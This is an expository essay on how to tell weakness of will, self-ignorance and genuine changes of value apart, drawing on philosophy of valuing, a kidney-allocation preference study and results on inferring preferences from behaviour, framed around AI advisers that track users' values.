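# Theories of Value Change: Telling Akrasia, Self-Ignorance and Legitimate New Values Apart

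## Telling a change of values from a lapse or a mistake

A theory of value change explains how people come to hold new values and let go of old ones, and how such a change differs from things that look like it. Someone who stops living by a value may have stopped holding it, may hold it as firmly as ever but have given in to temptation, or may have been wrong from the start about what they cared for. Philosophers have long studied these possibilities, mostly in separate literatures on weakness of will, self-knowledge and the acquisition of values. The call for one theory to cover them all is recent. Lang (2025) made it in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* while asking how an AI adviser could help people live by their own values.

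Lang's central case is a lapsed vegetarian. Suppose she is staying with a generous host who has cooked a meat dish, and she asks her adviser whether to eat it. All the adviser's records indicate that she wants to be a vegetarian again, so the adviser reminds her of that aim, but she answers that the aim is not hers.

She may be right that her values have changed, or she may just be tempted by the smell of the dish. A friend across the table would face the same puzzle, and Lang grants that it is much older than the technology. People can already recognize an excuse, but they also accept that values can really change, which is part of why they are allowed to rewrite a will, revise an advance directive about their medical care, divorce, or withdraw consent they gave earlier.

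She is not unusual. *Staying Vegetarian and Vegan* (Stahler, Mangels and Wasserman, 2025) reports a YouGov poll of 2,769 American adults in which 5% were former vegetarians who had kept to the diet for at least three years, and 4% were vegetarian or vegan at the time. The poll question was about what people ate, so the answers don't show what they valued.

### Values, desires and judgments

Several different things could have changed in the vegetarian, and people often don't distinguish them in everyday speech. A value, as the term is used here, is something a person holds to be worth caring about, and it guides their choices, emotions and reasons over time. Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, gives the example of a woman who values being a parent. She makes plans that include her child, enjoys their time together, minds when she misses the ballet recital, and considers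 how she has done as a parent when she asks how her life is going. The vegetarian's value, if she has it, works the same way. She looks up the menu before agreeing to a restaurant, and she sees a year without meat as a success. In *An Important Part of Who I am*, a study of why people keep to their diets, one vegetarian spoke of pride in standing up for a belief, and another of the guilt and disgust that eating meat now brings.

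Tiberius allows that a person's motives, feelings and judgments about something can fail to match, so that they value it less than completely. One plate of stew, or one evening without guilt, therefore does not show that the vegetarian has lost the value.

A desire can be much slighter. She may want the stew only while it is in front of her, without planning around it or thinking her life would be poorer without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as an agent's own evaluation of one thing relative to another, as when she prefers the stew to the plain rice. Only some preferences express values. If she would rather eat the meat than hurt her host, her preference may come from valuing courtesy and not from greed.

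A change in what she believes to be true can change her diet without changing her values. If she comes to think that going without meat is making her ill, she may start eating it again and still care about animals as much as before.

Her better judgment is her own verdict, all things considered, on what it would be best to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains, "better" means the option she ranks higher overall, and her ranking may be a poor one. The verdict can also conflict with any one of her values. She may care about animals and still conclude that tonight she ought to eat what her host has cooked. If she then eats it, she has neither lapsed nor changed her values, though an adviser that knew only her diet and the menu would probably suspect one or the other.

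### Advisers that follow a person's values

The old puzzle became a design problem when philosophers began to propose AI advisers that would work from each user's own values. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) object that earlier proposals treat a person's morality as static. Some would build a moral code into the machine, while others would reason from the user's stated principles until the user thought to update them. A "Socratic" assistant, which questions users about their values and tests their reasoning, comes closer, but Giubilini and colleagues think it still relies too heavily on introspection.

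Giubilini and colleagues argue that much self-knowledge comes another way. People work out what they value partly from what they have done, and they tend to remember their actions in a flattering light. The paper therefore proposes iSAGE, a personalized language model that would learn from material the user selects: reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, answers to questionnaires, transcripts of conversations about dilemmas, and perhaps records of behaviour. It would infer from users' past choices which values they tend to put above others and what they would therefore probably do. It would present these conclusions with its reasons and degree of confidence, and users could disagree. The paper is theoretical, and Giubilini and colleagues did not build or test the system.

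The worked example for iSAGE is Alex, a woman who cares about family and loyalty. She calls her parents every week and visits every holiday until a new job brings long hours and constant travel. iSAGE could detect from her calendar and email that she was visiting less often, point out the gap between her values and her conduct, and suggest video calls before her trips. It could also report that over the past year family and loyalty have become less dominant values for her, relative to career and success.

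Alex's calendar supports two different diagnoses. She may value her family as much as ever and be falling short, or she may have come to value it less. Giubilini and colleagues would show her the pattern and let her judge whether it fits the person she means to become. That is sensible as long as her answer settles the matter, but in the vegetarian's case the answer is itself in doubt.

They also expect that people who see such a gap may close it by changing either their behavior or their ideals. They worry that a committed environmentalist might learn from the system how far short they have fallen, lose heart and give up on the cause. The proposal has no rule for deciding whether the adviser should then remove environmentalism from that person's values.

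Lang proposes an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the user as she is now and one of her aspirational self, the person she wants to be. Both draw on what she says in interviews and questionnaires and on data such as her searches, purchases and fitness tracker readings. Lang wants both sources because data can mislead without interpretation, and people can deceive an adviser or know themselves badly. The adviser compares the two models and looks for the reply most likely to narrow the distance between them.

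The model of the aspirational self is the less reliable of the two. Most people have only a sketch of who they want to be, and it may be romantic or contradictory. The vegetarian might want to be a strict vegetarian, or just someone who thinks harder about what she eats, and these aspirations could lead her to give the host different answers. The sketch also changes. An experience can transform what matters to a person, a value can appeal to her less once she knows it better, and her priorities can drift so slowly that she notices only after a quarrel. Lang therefore makes both models revisable. This seems plainly right, but an adviser that can revise its model of a person needs some way to tell when it should.

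### The Anchoring Problem

Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem, the difficulty of deciding which version of a person, earlier or later, actual or hoped for, to base advice on. Two simple policies are to "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user set out with, or to "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she professes now.

Each policy fails in a predictable way. Suppose the vegetarian has spent a year thinking about animals and food and has come to believe, for reasons she can state, that there is nothing wrong with eating meat from a well-run farm. An adviser anchored to her original values would keep recommending vegetarian meals indefinitely. Now suppose she has done no such thinking and is just hungry. An adviser that follows her current preferences would drop vegetarianism from her aims at dinner and restore it at breakfast, when she regrets what she ate. Because it would never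 contradict her, it couldn't help her stay vegetarian, which is what she had asked it to do.

A waiting period between the two policies does not obviously fix them. Some lapses last for years, and some real changes happen in a week, after a bereavement or a conversion. How long someone has said something is some evidence, but it does not distinguish a person who has changed her mind from one who has grown used to her excuse.

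The vegetarian denies that the adviser's model of her aspirational self describes her. Lang contrasts her with someone who wants to lose twenty pounds, but not within a month and not by any means necessary. That person accepts the aim but disputes the schedule, so the adviser can fix the problem by adding the schedule to its model.

If the two sides have understood each other, Lang sees three possible explanations of such a disavowal:

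1. The model was wrong. The adviser misread her, or its picture was too coarse to fit this situation.
2. Her values changed. The picture was accurate once, and she has since become someone it does not fit.
3. She is akratic or self-ignorant. The picture is still accurate, and she denies it because she has given in to temptation or does not know her own mind.

Her wording is a first clue. Saying that she has "never" cared about this suggests an error in the model, while saying that she "no longer" cares suggests a change in her values. But the clue is reliable only if she is sincere and knows herself reasonably well. In the third situation, she will say one of the same two things falsely, so an adviser that relies on wording alone will mistake every akratic or self-deceived user for one of the other two cases.

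Surveys of people who have given up vegetarianism suggest that each of the three explanations fits some cases. In 2014 Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, surveyed current and former vegetarians and vegans in the United States. Of those who had stopped, 58% said they had not seen the diet as part of their identity. An adviser that had treated vegetarianism as central to such a person's aspirations might well have been wrong about them from the start. The 37% who were interested in resuming the diet look more like people who had lapsed. But health was their main reason, and someone who first gave up meat for the animals' sake and does so again for her health has not simply resumed her old value. The reasons people gave for stopping were mostly mundane. Of 908 usable answers, 32% mentioned dissatisfaction with the food, 26% health and 13% social difficulties.

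Outright changes of moral view may be rarer. The blog post *Vegetarianism and Moral Self-Deception* quotes a survey of former vegetarians, about half of whom had first given up meat for ethical reasons. Only two said they had started eating meat again because their views on killing animals had changed, and most were still concerned about the ethics of eating animals. This is some reason to doubt that a return to meat usually reflects a new moral outlook. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because it consists of people's own accounts of their values, like the one the vegetarian gave her adviser.

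### A definition and a sign for each condition

Lang concludes that an adviser cannot settle such questions by reasoning them through with the user, the method Lang favours, unless it has a theory of value change to work with. A reply to a critic, Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, repeats the point and counts the theory among the few commitments on which an adviser cannot stay neutral. The theory has to cover two failure states, akrasia and self-ignorance, and a set of success states: upholding values one holds, acting on values one aspires to, and legitimately acquiring new values or exchanging old ones for them. In one line each, with the vegetarian to illustrate:

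| Condition | What it is | How it might look at the host's table |
|---|---|---|
| Akrasia | Freely and intentionally acting against one's better judgment | She eats the stew while judging that she ought to decline it |
| Self-ignorance | Being mistaken or in the dark about what one values or why one acts | She says that she does not care about animals, and she does |
| Upholding a held value | Acting on a value one already has | She declines, because animals matter to her |
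| Acting on an aspirational value | Acting for the sake of a value one is still working to acquire and does not yet fully grasp | She declines, only half seeing the point, in order to become someone who sees it |
| Legitimate acquisition or exchange | Coming to hold a new value, or trading an old one for it, in a way that gives others reason to respect the change | She eats the stew with a clear conscience, having thought her way to a different view |

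The last column shows why definitions will not be enough. Two of the five women eat the stew, two decline it, and the self-ignorant woman might do either. Someone who saw only whether each woman ate could not tell the two who eat apart, or the two who decline. A usable theory must therefore give each definition a sign that other people could observe in what the woman says, what she feels, how she explains herself or what she does next month.

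Guilt is one possible sign of a lapse rather than a change of values, since people seldom feel guilty about neglecting something that doesn't matter to them. Faunalytics' *Eating Meat To Fit In* summarises a study in which just over half of the vegetarians and vegans who had eaten meat reacted negatively, and guilt was the most common negative feeling. But 22% described the experience as positive. Some of them may have changed their values, some may never have valued avoiding meat, and some may have enjoyed the meal even though they still did.

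## What counts as a change of value

Guilt can also outlast a value. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) describes someone raised to think that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it even though he no longer sees any justification for staying married. People often express such attitudes in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them, but Watson denies that these attitudes are values. A former vegetarian who flinches at her first steak may be in the same position. Whether her values have changed depends on what valuing is, and philosophers disagree about that.

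### Two accounts of valuing

Watson contrasts valuing with desiring. To value something is to think it good or worthwhile, and he holds that thinking so already gives a person some motive to pursue it. A desire can arise without any such thought, as in his example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no merit in the injury, not even a small merit that other considerations outweigh. More often, people value what they desire but want it more than their own estimate of its worth warrants.

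Watson distinguishes two systems in a person. Her valuational system is the set of considerations that, combined with her factual beliefs, yields her judgments about what to do, all things considered. Her motivational system is whatever moves her to act. The two must overlap a good deal, because something that never inclined her to act would not be one of her values. But she can also be moved to do something other than what she judges best, and then she acts on something other than her values. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

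On this view, a person's values change only if her valuational system changes. Gaining or losing a craving may transform what she does without changing her values. She also cannot drop all her values at once, because she can disown some of her ends only from the standpoint of others that she keeps.

The account also implies that some moments are better than others for asking a person what she values. Watson notes that a desire can temporarily colour her evaluations, so that she calls its object good while she wants it and regrets that judgment once the desire passes. It is sensible to wait for a cool moment, but it is much harder to tell whether she is also free of self-deception then.

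According to Kubala (2017) in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, Watson wrote in 1987 that his earlier account had conflated valuing with judging good. Someone can judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature and have no wish to read one. People have limited time and feeling, so they can recognize far more good things than they can care about.

Samuel Scheffler's essay on valuing, in his collection *Equality and Tradition*, leaves room for this. He argues that valuing is a distinctive attitude, and neither a kind of desire nor just a belief that something is valuable. Kubala sets out his four conditions for valuing something for its own sake:

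1. The person believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, depending on the context.
3. She is disposed to experience those emotions as appropriate.
4. She is disposed to treat some considerations about it as reasons for action when she deliberates.

Someone who values going to the opera thinks it worthwhile and gives it some priority when she plans her week. She is ecstatic at the end of *Götterdämmerung* and disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance, and neither reaction embarrasses her.

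If valuing has several components, a value can change in part. Suppose that over ten years opera gradually stops moving a subscriber, though she still thinks it magnificent and renews her subscription. On Watson's 1975 account, her values would not have changed, because her judgment and conduct are the same. On Scheffler's account, she has lost one component of valuing. Strictly, he makes all four of his conditions for valuing necessary, so she would stop valuing opera as soon as one of them failed. It seems more accurate to say, with Tiberius, that she now values it less completely.

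Kubala doubts that valuing something requires believing it worthwhile. His example is Rafael, who thinks professional sport is a waste of time and money but is living in Munich during the 2008 European Cup. Rafael starts watching matches in pubs and learning about the players. He is frustrated when Spain scores in the final, and he isn't ashamed of his frustration. Yet he still doesn't think following football is a worthy pursuit. A defender of Scheffler could reply that Rafael values only the buzz of the tournament, so Kubala suggests checking whether he keeps watching after it ends. If he does, his feelings and habits have changed but his opinion has not. On Watson's 1975 account, he has merely acquired a desire. Either way, asking only for his opinion of football would not reveal the change.

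### Changes that only look like changes of value

People's choices can change while all four of Scheffler's conditions still hold. The simplest reason is new information, as with the vegetarian who comes to think her diet is making her ill. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, call the resulting preference derived. Their example is someone who wants a particular lottery ticket once she learns that it has won, because she preferred winning all along. Her fundamental preferences, which no other preference grounds or justifies, have not changed.

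Information can also change people more deeply. In another of their examples, a sociable person loses her taste for company after a letter tells her that someone she loved has died. The news gives her no reason to think company is less worthwhile. The better test is therefore whether the new fact, together with what she already wanted, would justify her new preference, not just whether she has learned something new.

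Some economists have tried to treat every apparent change of taste like the lottery ticket. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued that fundamental preferences are stable and the same for everyone. On this view, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and later gave them up wanted social distinction throughout, and only the jackets that conferred it changed. This explains fashion fairly well, but it is too easy as a general method, because one can always suppose a deeper, more abstract preference that stayed the same. Nora Ammann (2023) makes this objection in *1. Premise one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, using the case of Garry, who comes to love poetry. One could say that he only ever valued pleasure and has found a new source of it, but this would not help predict whether he will come to like jazz.

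Circumstances can change while values don't. If the opera lover moves to a town a day's journey from the nearest opera house, she will stop going, but she will mind, and she will probably buy a ticket if a company comes on tour.

Coercion is easy to recognize when someone acts against their values at gunpoint. Ammann calls this "pretend" change. Cases of milder pressure are harder. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, mentions Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, Jews who converted to Christianity to remove an obstacle to their careers. She suggests that for converts like these, changing religion could be an ordinary decision, even though from outside it looks as deep as a change of values can be.

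Mood and fatigue affect what people say about their values as well as what they do. After a week without sleep, a mother may say she no longer cares about being a parent. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing as an attitude that underlies emotions and motives that are stable across time and circumstances. A feeling that lifts after one good night's sleep does not show that she has lost such an attitude. A depression that lasts two years is a harder case because her dispositions have been different for a long time. Whether to say that the illness is masking the value or that the value has gone may depend on whether it returns when she recovers.

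Finally, working out what an old value requires can look like a change of value. A father who believes in treating his children alike realizes that he paid for his son's driving lessons but not his daughter's, so he pays for hers. His conduct has changed because he has applied the same principle to a case he had overlooked.

### Replacement, development and refinement

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of genuine value change. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue, as when Anna changes her view of the moral standing of animals and gives up meat. In development, a person adds a value without losing any, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. In refinement, a person's existing value becomes more nuanced. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks that it also rules out deceiving people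 by other means.

Ammann proposes two criteria for a genuine change of value, and treats its legitimacy as a separate question. The change must be substantive enough to show in the person's practical reasoning and behaviour, and it must have been possible for her to develop differently. In Ammann's example, a child who finds all violence atrocious might grow up to be a pacifist, or might conclude that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. The early aversion does not determine which view the child will reach, so the adult's view is more than a development of something already there. The father's principle left him much less room to develop differently, so he has not changed his values.

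The requirement that another path be possible is the more doubtful of the two. Ammann admits that it leaves open what kind of possibility is relevant. It also excludes too much. If every child came to care about romantic love, however they were brought up, each would still have gained new beliefs, new emotions and new reasons for action. That looks like a change of values even if nothing could have prevented it. The requirement works better for distinguishing refining a value from merely applying it.

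Clara's case passes that test because she could have refined honesty differently, for example by deciding that white lies are acceptable or that an honest act counts for less if she does it reluctantly. It is less clear that her change is a refinement. One could equally say that she kept her old value, not lying, and added another, not misleading people, which would make it development. Ammann does not claim that the three kinds exclude each other, and the definitions alone do not settle which kind this is, since they do not specify where one value stops and the next begins.

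Clara's reasons might show whether she has refined her value of honesty or developed a new value. Suppose she says that she always objected to lies because they leave people with false beliefs, and has realized that a carefully worded truth can do the same. Her new concern then rests on the old one, so it is natural to call the change a refinement. If she would go on minding misleading truths even if she stopped minding lies, that suggests a second value. The test will not always give one answer, because her concern could be mixed, like that of a citizen Strohmaier and Messerli describe, who prefers democracy for its own sake and also because it seems better at fighting corruption. For someone trying to follow her values, the difference affects what to expect next. If Clara has refined honesty, an argument that undermined her objection to lying should weaken both concerns, whereas if she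 has developed a new value, she could lose either concern and keep the other.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Replacement, development and refinement differ in what changes. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, and again in *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit instead distinguished large changes in a person's life by how they come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists *Big Decisions* as a forerunner of work on experiences that transform people.

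A person opts when she makes a choice that she knows is likely to transform her beliefs and desires and would be prohibitively hard to undo. The option she rejected stays on her mind, and she may measure the success of her life against it. Ullmann-Margalit tentatively suggests Edward VIII, who gave up the throne to marry, as an example. A convert makes an equally momentous change but doesn't feel that she is choosing between real alternatives. She feels that there is no other way, and typically comes to see her earlier life as wrong. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that Tolstoy was a convert when he went to live as a peasant. Someone who drifts knows that she is making a series of small decisions, but not that they add up to anything. She notices only in retrospect that they have determined her career or her marriage.

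An observer often can't tell opting, conversion and drift apart from the act alone, because they differ mainly in how the person sees her situation. Her own account is therefore useful evidence, though each kind of change distorts it differently. Someone who opted can usually say what she gave up. A convert may describe her former values too harshly. Someone who has drifted may sincerely deny that anything has changed. Ullmann-Margalit also speculates that people who find a big choice unbearable may arrange for one option to seem inevitable, so even a sincere report that they had no choice is not conclusive.

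Asking for reasons would be of little use if people made their largest changes without any. A note in *Big Decisions* describes a man who hesitated to have children because parenthood had made his friends boring. He had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He disapproved of his new preferences before he acquired them but approved of them afterwards, so it is unclear which standards should decide whether he chose well. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) quotes Ullmann-Margalit's conclusion that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

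Ben-Menahem agrees that this often happens but not that it must. The argument assumes that a person's deepest values work like the axioms of a deductive system, which nobody can prove or refute from within. People's convictions are much less orderly. People can drop a principle when they see that it has consequences they cannot accept, much as scientists give up a theory that keeps failing its tests. This seems right, so even someone whose outlook has changed completely may be able to explain why.

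### The kidney-allocation study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in people's moral preferences by asking them the same questions repeatedly. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past drinking and past violent crimes.

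Each session contained 60 such pairs. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and features to stop people remembering them. These six ranged from easy pairs, in which most features favoured the same patient, to pairs with four features favouring each patient. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and the results are for this group.

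The first measure, response stability, is how often a person gave their most common answer to a repeated pair. On average, people departed from that answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone tossing a coin would do so a little more than a third of the time. Answers were less stable on difficult pairs and among people who took more features into account. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes are not just random noise. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a person with fixed priorities and some random error would also change their answer more often when the decision was close.

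The second measure, model stability, is meant to detect changes in the priorities behind the answers. For each session the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted a person's choices from the eight features. They then ran the models from two sessions on 10,000 random pairs and compared the predictions, correcting for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

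Two models that agreed on 80% of pairs would score 0.6 if chance alone would give 50%. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

The researchers then divided people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They begin with fairly simple priorities and rely more and more on the features that matter most to them |
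| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They simplify in the same way, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weigh many features throughout, and their priorities change little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They weigh many features and change the weights considerably, perhaps because they take each case afresh or answer partly at random |

The groups come from splits at the median, so their sizes do not show how common instability is. As evidence for the last mechanism, Keswani and colleagues report that shifts in the weights rose strongly across sessions in the corresponding group, but their measure is a running total, which cannot fall.

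Instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's answers was wrong 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model trained on everyone's answers. For the doubly unstable group, predictions also got worse with time. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate rose with the number of questions in between for three of the four training sessions. The trend narrowly missed statistical significance for the fourth.

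The groups that simplified show why a measured change is hard to interpret. By the later sessions, these people relied on fewer features. They may have been tired and saved effort by looking only at what mattered most to them. In that case, an AI system meant to reflect their preferences should rely on the earlier answers, which they gave after considering everything. Or they may have worked out their priorities by making choices, as people often do with unfamiliar questions, in which case the later answers would be the better guide. Both explanations predict the same narrowing, so the choices alone cannot show which is right. The researchers asked people to describe their strategy, but only at the end and only if they had completed all five sessions, so the replies could not show how anyone's thinking had changed during the study.

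The study was also short, as people who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Choices are evidence mainly about the last of Scheffler's conditions, what a person treats as a reason. The study did not track whether participants came to feel differently about patients who drank or had committed crimes, or whether they would have stood by their new priorities a month later.

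## Why choices alone cannot show whether values changed

More pairs of patients would not have settled whether the people in the kidney study were getting tired or working out their priorities, because choices alone cannot distinguish the two. An invented example with small numbers shows why.

### The dinner calculation

Suppose a woman who thinks of herself as a vegetarian eats 27 meat-free dinners out of 30 in one month and 12 out of 30 in the next. A standard model of choice connects such counts with the strength of her inclinations:

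probability of a meat-free dinner = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Here d is the net pull of the meat-free option, meaning whatever draws her towards it minus whatever draws her towards meat. When d is zero, she is equally likely to choose either. We can estimate d from the counts by taking the natural logarithm of the odds of her choosing the meat-free option. The odds were 27 to 3 in the first month, which gives a net pull of 2.20, and 12 to 18 in the second, which gives −0.41. The net pull fell by 2.60, using the unrounded values.

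Now split d into the weight of her value and the strength of her temptation, and suppose that these began at 3.20 and 1.00.

| | Weight of the value | Strength of the temptation | Expected meat-free dinners out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 3.20 | 1.00 | 27 |
| Second month, if her value dropped | 0.60 | 1.00 | 12 |
| Second month, if temptation grew | 3.20 | 3.60 | 12 |

The last two rows fit the second month equally well. So does any mixture of them, such as a value that fell by 1.30 while the temptation grew by 1.30. Observing ten more years of dinners would give a more exact estimate of d, but would not show how to divide it between value and temptation.

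The counts do bear on one other explanation, that she has become careless about what she eats. Carelessness would move the probability of a meat-free dinner towards one half but not below it, so it could not make her favour meat. But 30 dinners are too few to rule out carelessness, because someone who tossed a coin every evening would eat 12 or fewer meat-free dinners in about 18% of months.

The same problem arises in two research fields that infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both. One is a branch of econometrics, and the other is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover an agent's "reward function", a numerical description of its goals. In both, the odds of a person's choices show only how much better one option is for her than another. One can also trivially fit any behaviour perfectly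 by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often she takes it. For the second month this gives −0.51 for meat and −0.92 for the alternative. The difference is still −0.41, but all of it now counts as what she wants.

The two readings predict different behavior when circumstances change. If the extra temptation came from a new housemate who fries bacon every evening, we would expect her to return to about 27 meat-free dinners when the housemate moves out, but if her value dropped, we would not. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can determine an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two sufficiently different environments. But the proof assumes a known rule connecting what the agent wants with what it does. When someone may be giving in to temptation, that rule is part of what the observer is trying to find out.

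### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing the rule. They describe a person as having a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and so includes all her biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy, which is what she would do in every situation she could face. The observer knows the whole policy and tries to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

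Choices alone do not determine a unique combination of reward function (what a person wants) and planner (how she turns wants into choices). For any reward function and any policy, meaning what she does in each situation, some planner leads from the one to the other. To prove this, choose the planner that produces that policy whatever the reward. A vegetarian's behaviour is therefore compatible with her caring deeply about animals, with her not caring at all, and with her wanting to eat as much meat as possible but being very bad at pursuing that goal. Since a situation can include the date and everything that has happened so far, the result also covers behaviour that changes over time. When her behaviour changes, her wants may have stayed the same while her planner got worse, or her wants may have changed while her planner stayed the same.

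The natural reply is that some of these explanations are ridiculous and that a sensible observer would prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and the argument then goes as follows:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the policy can be used to generate it, by applying one to the other. That takes one short instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
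2. A few more short instructions turn the policy into pairs that fit it but are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner just carries out the policy. In another, she wants exactly what she does and is perfectly rational. In a third, she wants the opposite of everything she does and always picks the worst option.
3. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
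4. Any pair, however sensible, also has a mirror image. Reverse the reward, and have the planner reverse it back before acting. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, so simplicity cannot tell what a person wants from its opposite.

A believable account of a person is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If believable accounts are longer, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer.

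One limit of the theorem is that program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct account of a person was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would work like that, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". They also argue, but do not prove, that believable accounts are longer, though the mirror-image result doesn't depend on this claim.

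Even if choices alone cannot show what people value, people may still have definite values, and it may be possible to find out what they are. People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what human beings tend to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these normative assumptions, and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. An observer who has some of these assumptions can learn about people's values from their behaviour.

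The theorem also covers only behaviour. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could inspect the procedure in her head might be able to tell which, provided they knew what each part of it stood for, which would be hard to know with a human brain.

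It is easy to rule out absurd explanations of the vegetarian's choices, such as that she is trying to be a carnivore and failing. But the explanations in the last two rows of the table for the dinner example are both ordinary, and choosing between them takes much more specific assumptions.

### Building lapses into the model

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) wrote specific assumptions into a program that simulates people walking around a small grid of streets, looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off by the shortest route to the Vegetarian Cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the shop.

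In the model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility. The dinner formula is the version for two options. The simulated people can plan badly because they have false beliefs, for instance about whether a noodle shop is open, or because they discount hyperbolically, which means giving extra weight to immediate rewards. A "sophisticated" person foresees that she will discount this way, while a "naive" one does not. Alice makes sense as a naive person who prefers the cafe, and Beth as a sophisticated one.

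The program then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the observed route. It weights each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, randomness and type by its prior probability and by how probable it makes that route. It finds two good explanations for Alice's route. Either she chooses very randomly, or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than doughnuts. If she liked the cafe much more, she would have walked past the shop.

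In another test, someone goes to the doughnut shop on two outings and to the cafe on one. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe. A version that did not allow for time-inconsistency inferred that the person prefers doughnuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise. Fifty people shown the same outings were nearly evenly split, with 54% choosing the cafe and a margin of error of seven points.

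This is a real advance on counting meals, partly because the evidence is richer. A detour around a doughnut shop suggests that someone is avoiding temptation, and the dinner record contains nothing like it. The rest of the advance comes from assumptions. Evans and colleagues allow only for false beliefs, time-inconsistency and random error. The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior probability they give to very random choice, and it rises if they lower that probability. They also treat undiscounted utility as what the person really prefers. Most people would agree, but this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

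The most important assumption here is that each person's utilities stay the same from one outing to the next. A change of values is not among the program's hypotheses, so the program could never diagnose one. Someone could add that hypothesis, but they would have to decide how often values change and how often temptations grow, which they could not learn from the dinner record.

Background information affects human judges too. Evans and colleagues showed Alice's route to people who had already seen two outings that suggested she liked the cafe, and these people rated temptation as the best explanation. Others, who saw no earlier outings and explained the route in their own words, more often suggested that she hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop or that she liked this one better.

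Knowing more about a person makes their choices easier to interpret. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may have misread the label and want tuna. If we know he hates anchovies, he probably made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx adds that we can infer some values from others, because people value many things as means to something else. An adviser could therefore look at the rest of the vegetarian's life. If she still refuses to buy leather and gives money to an animal sanctuary, a lapse becomes more likely. This seems to be the best evidence available without asking her, though she may have simply forgotten to cancel a standing donation.

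### Later results on the same problem

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much would remain uncertain to an observer who had unlimited data and the right model of a person's failings, when that person discounts hyperbolically. In their example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising has a value of −16, and the benefits have a value of 30. Each value is divided by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home, which is worth 0. After joining, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

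Skalse and Abate proved that in nearly every environment of the kind they study, different preferences can produce exactly the same behaviour in a person who discounts the future inconsistently, but would lead to different choices if she discounted consistently. An adviser most wants to know what she would do without the inconsistency. The proof concerns behaviour in one environment at a time, so watching her in several might narrow the range of preferences she could have.

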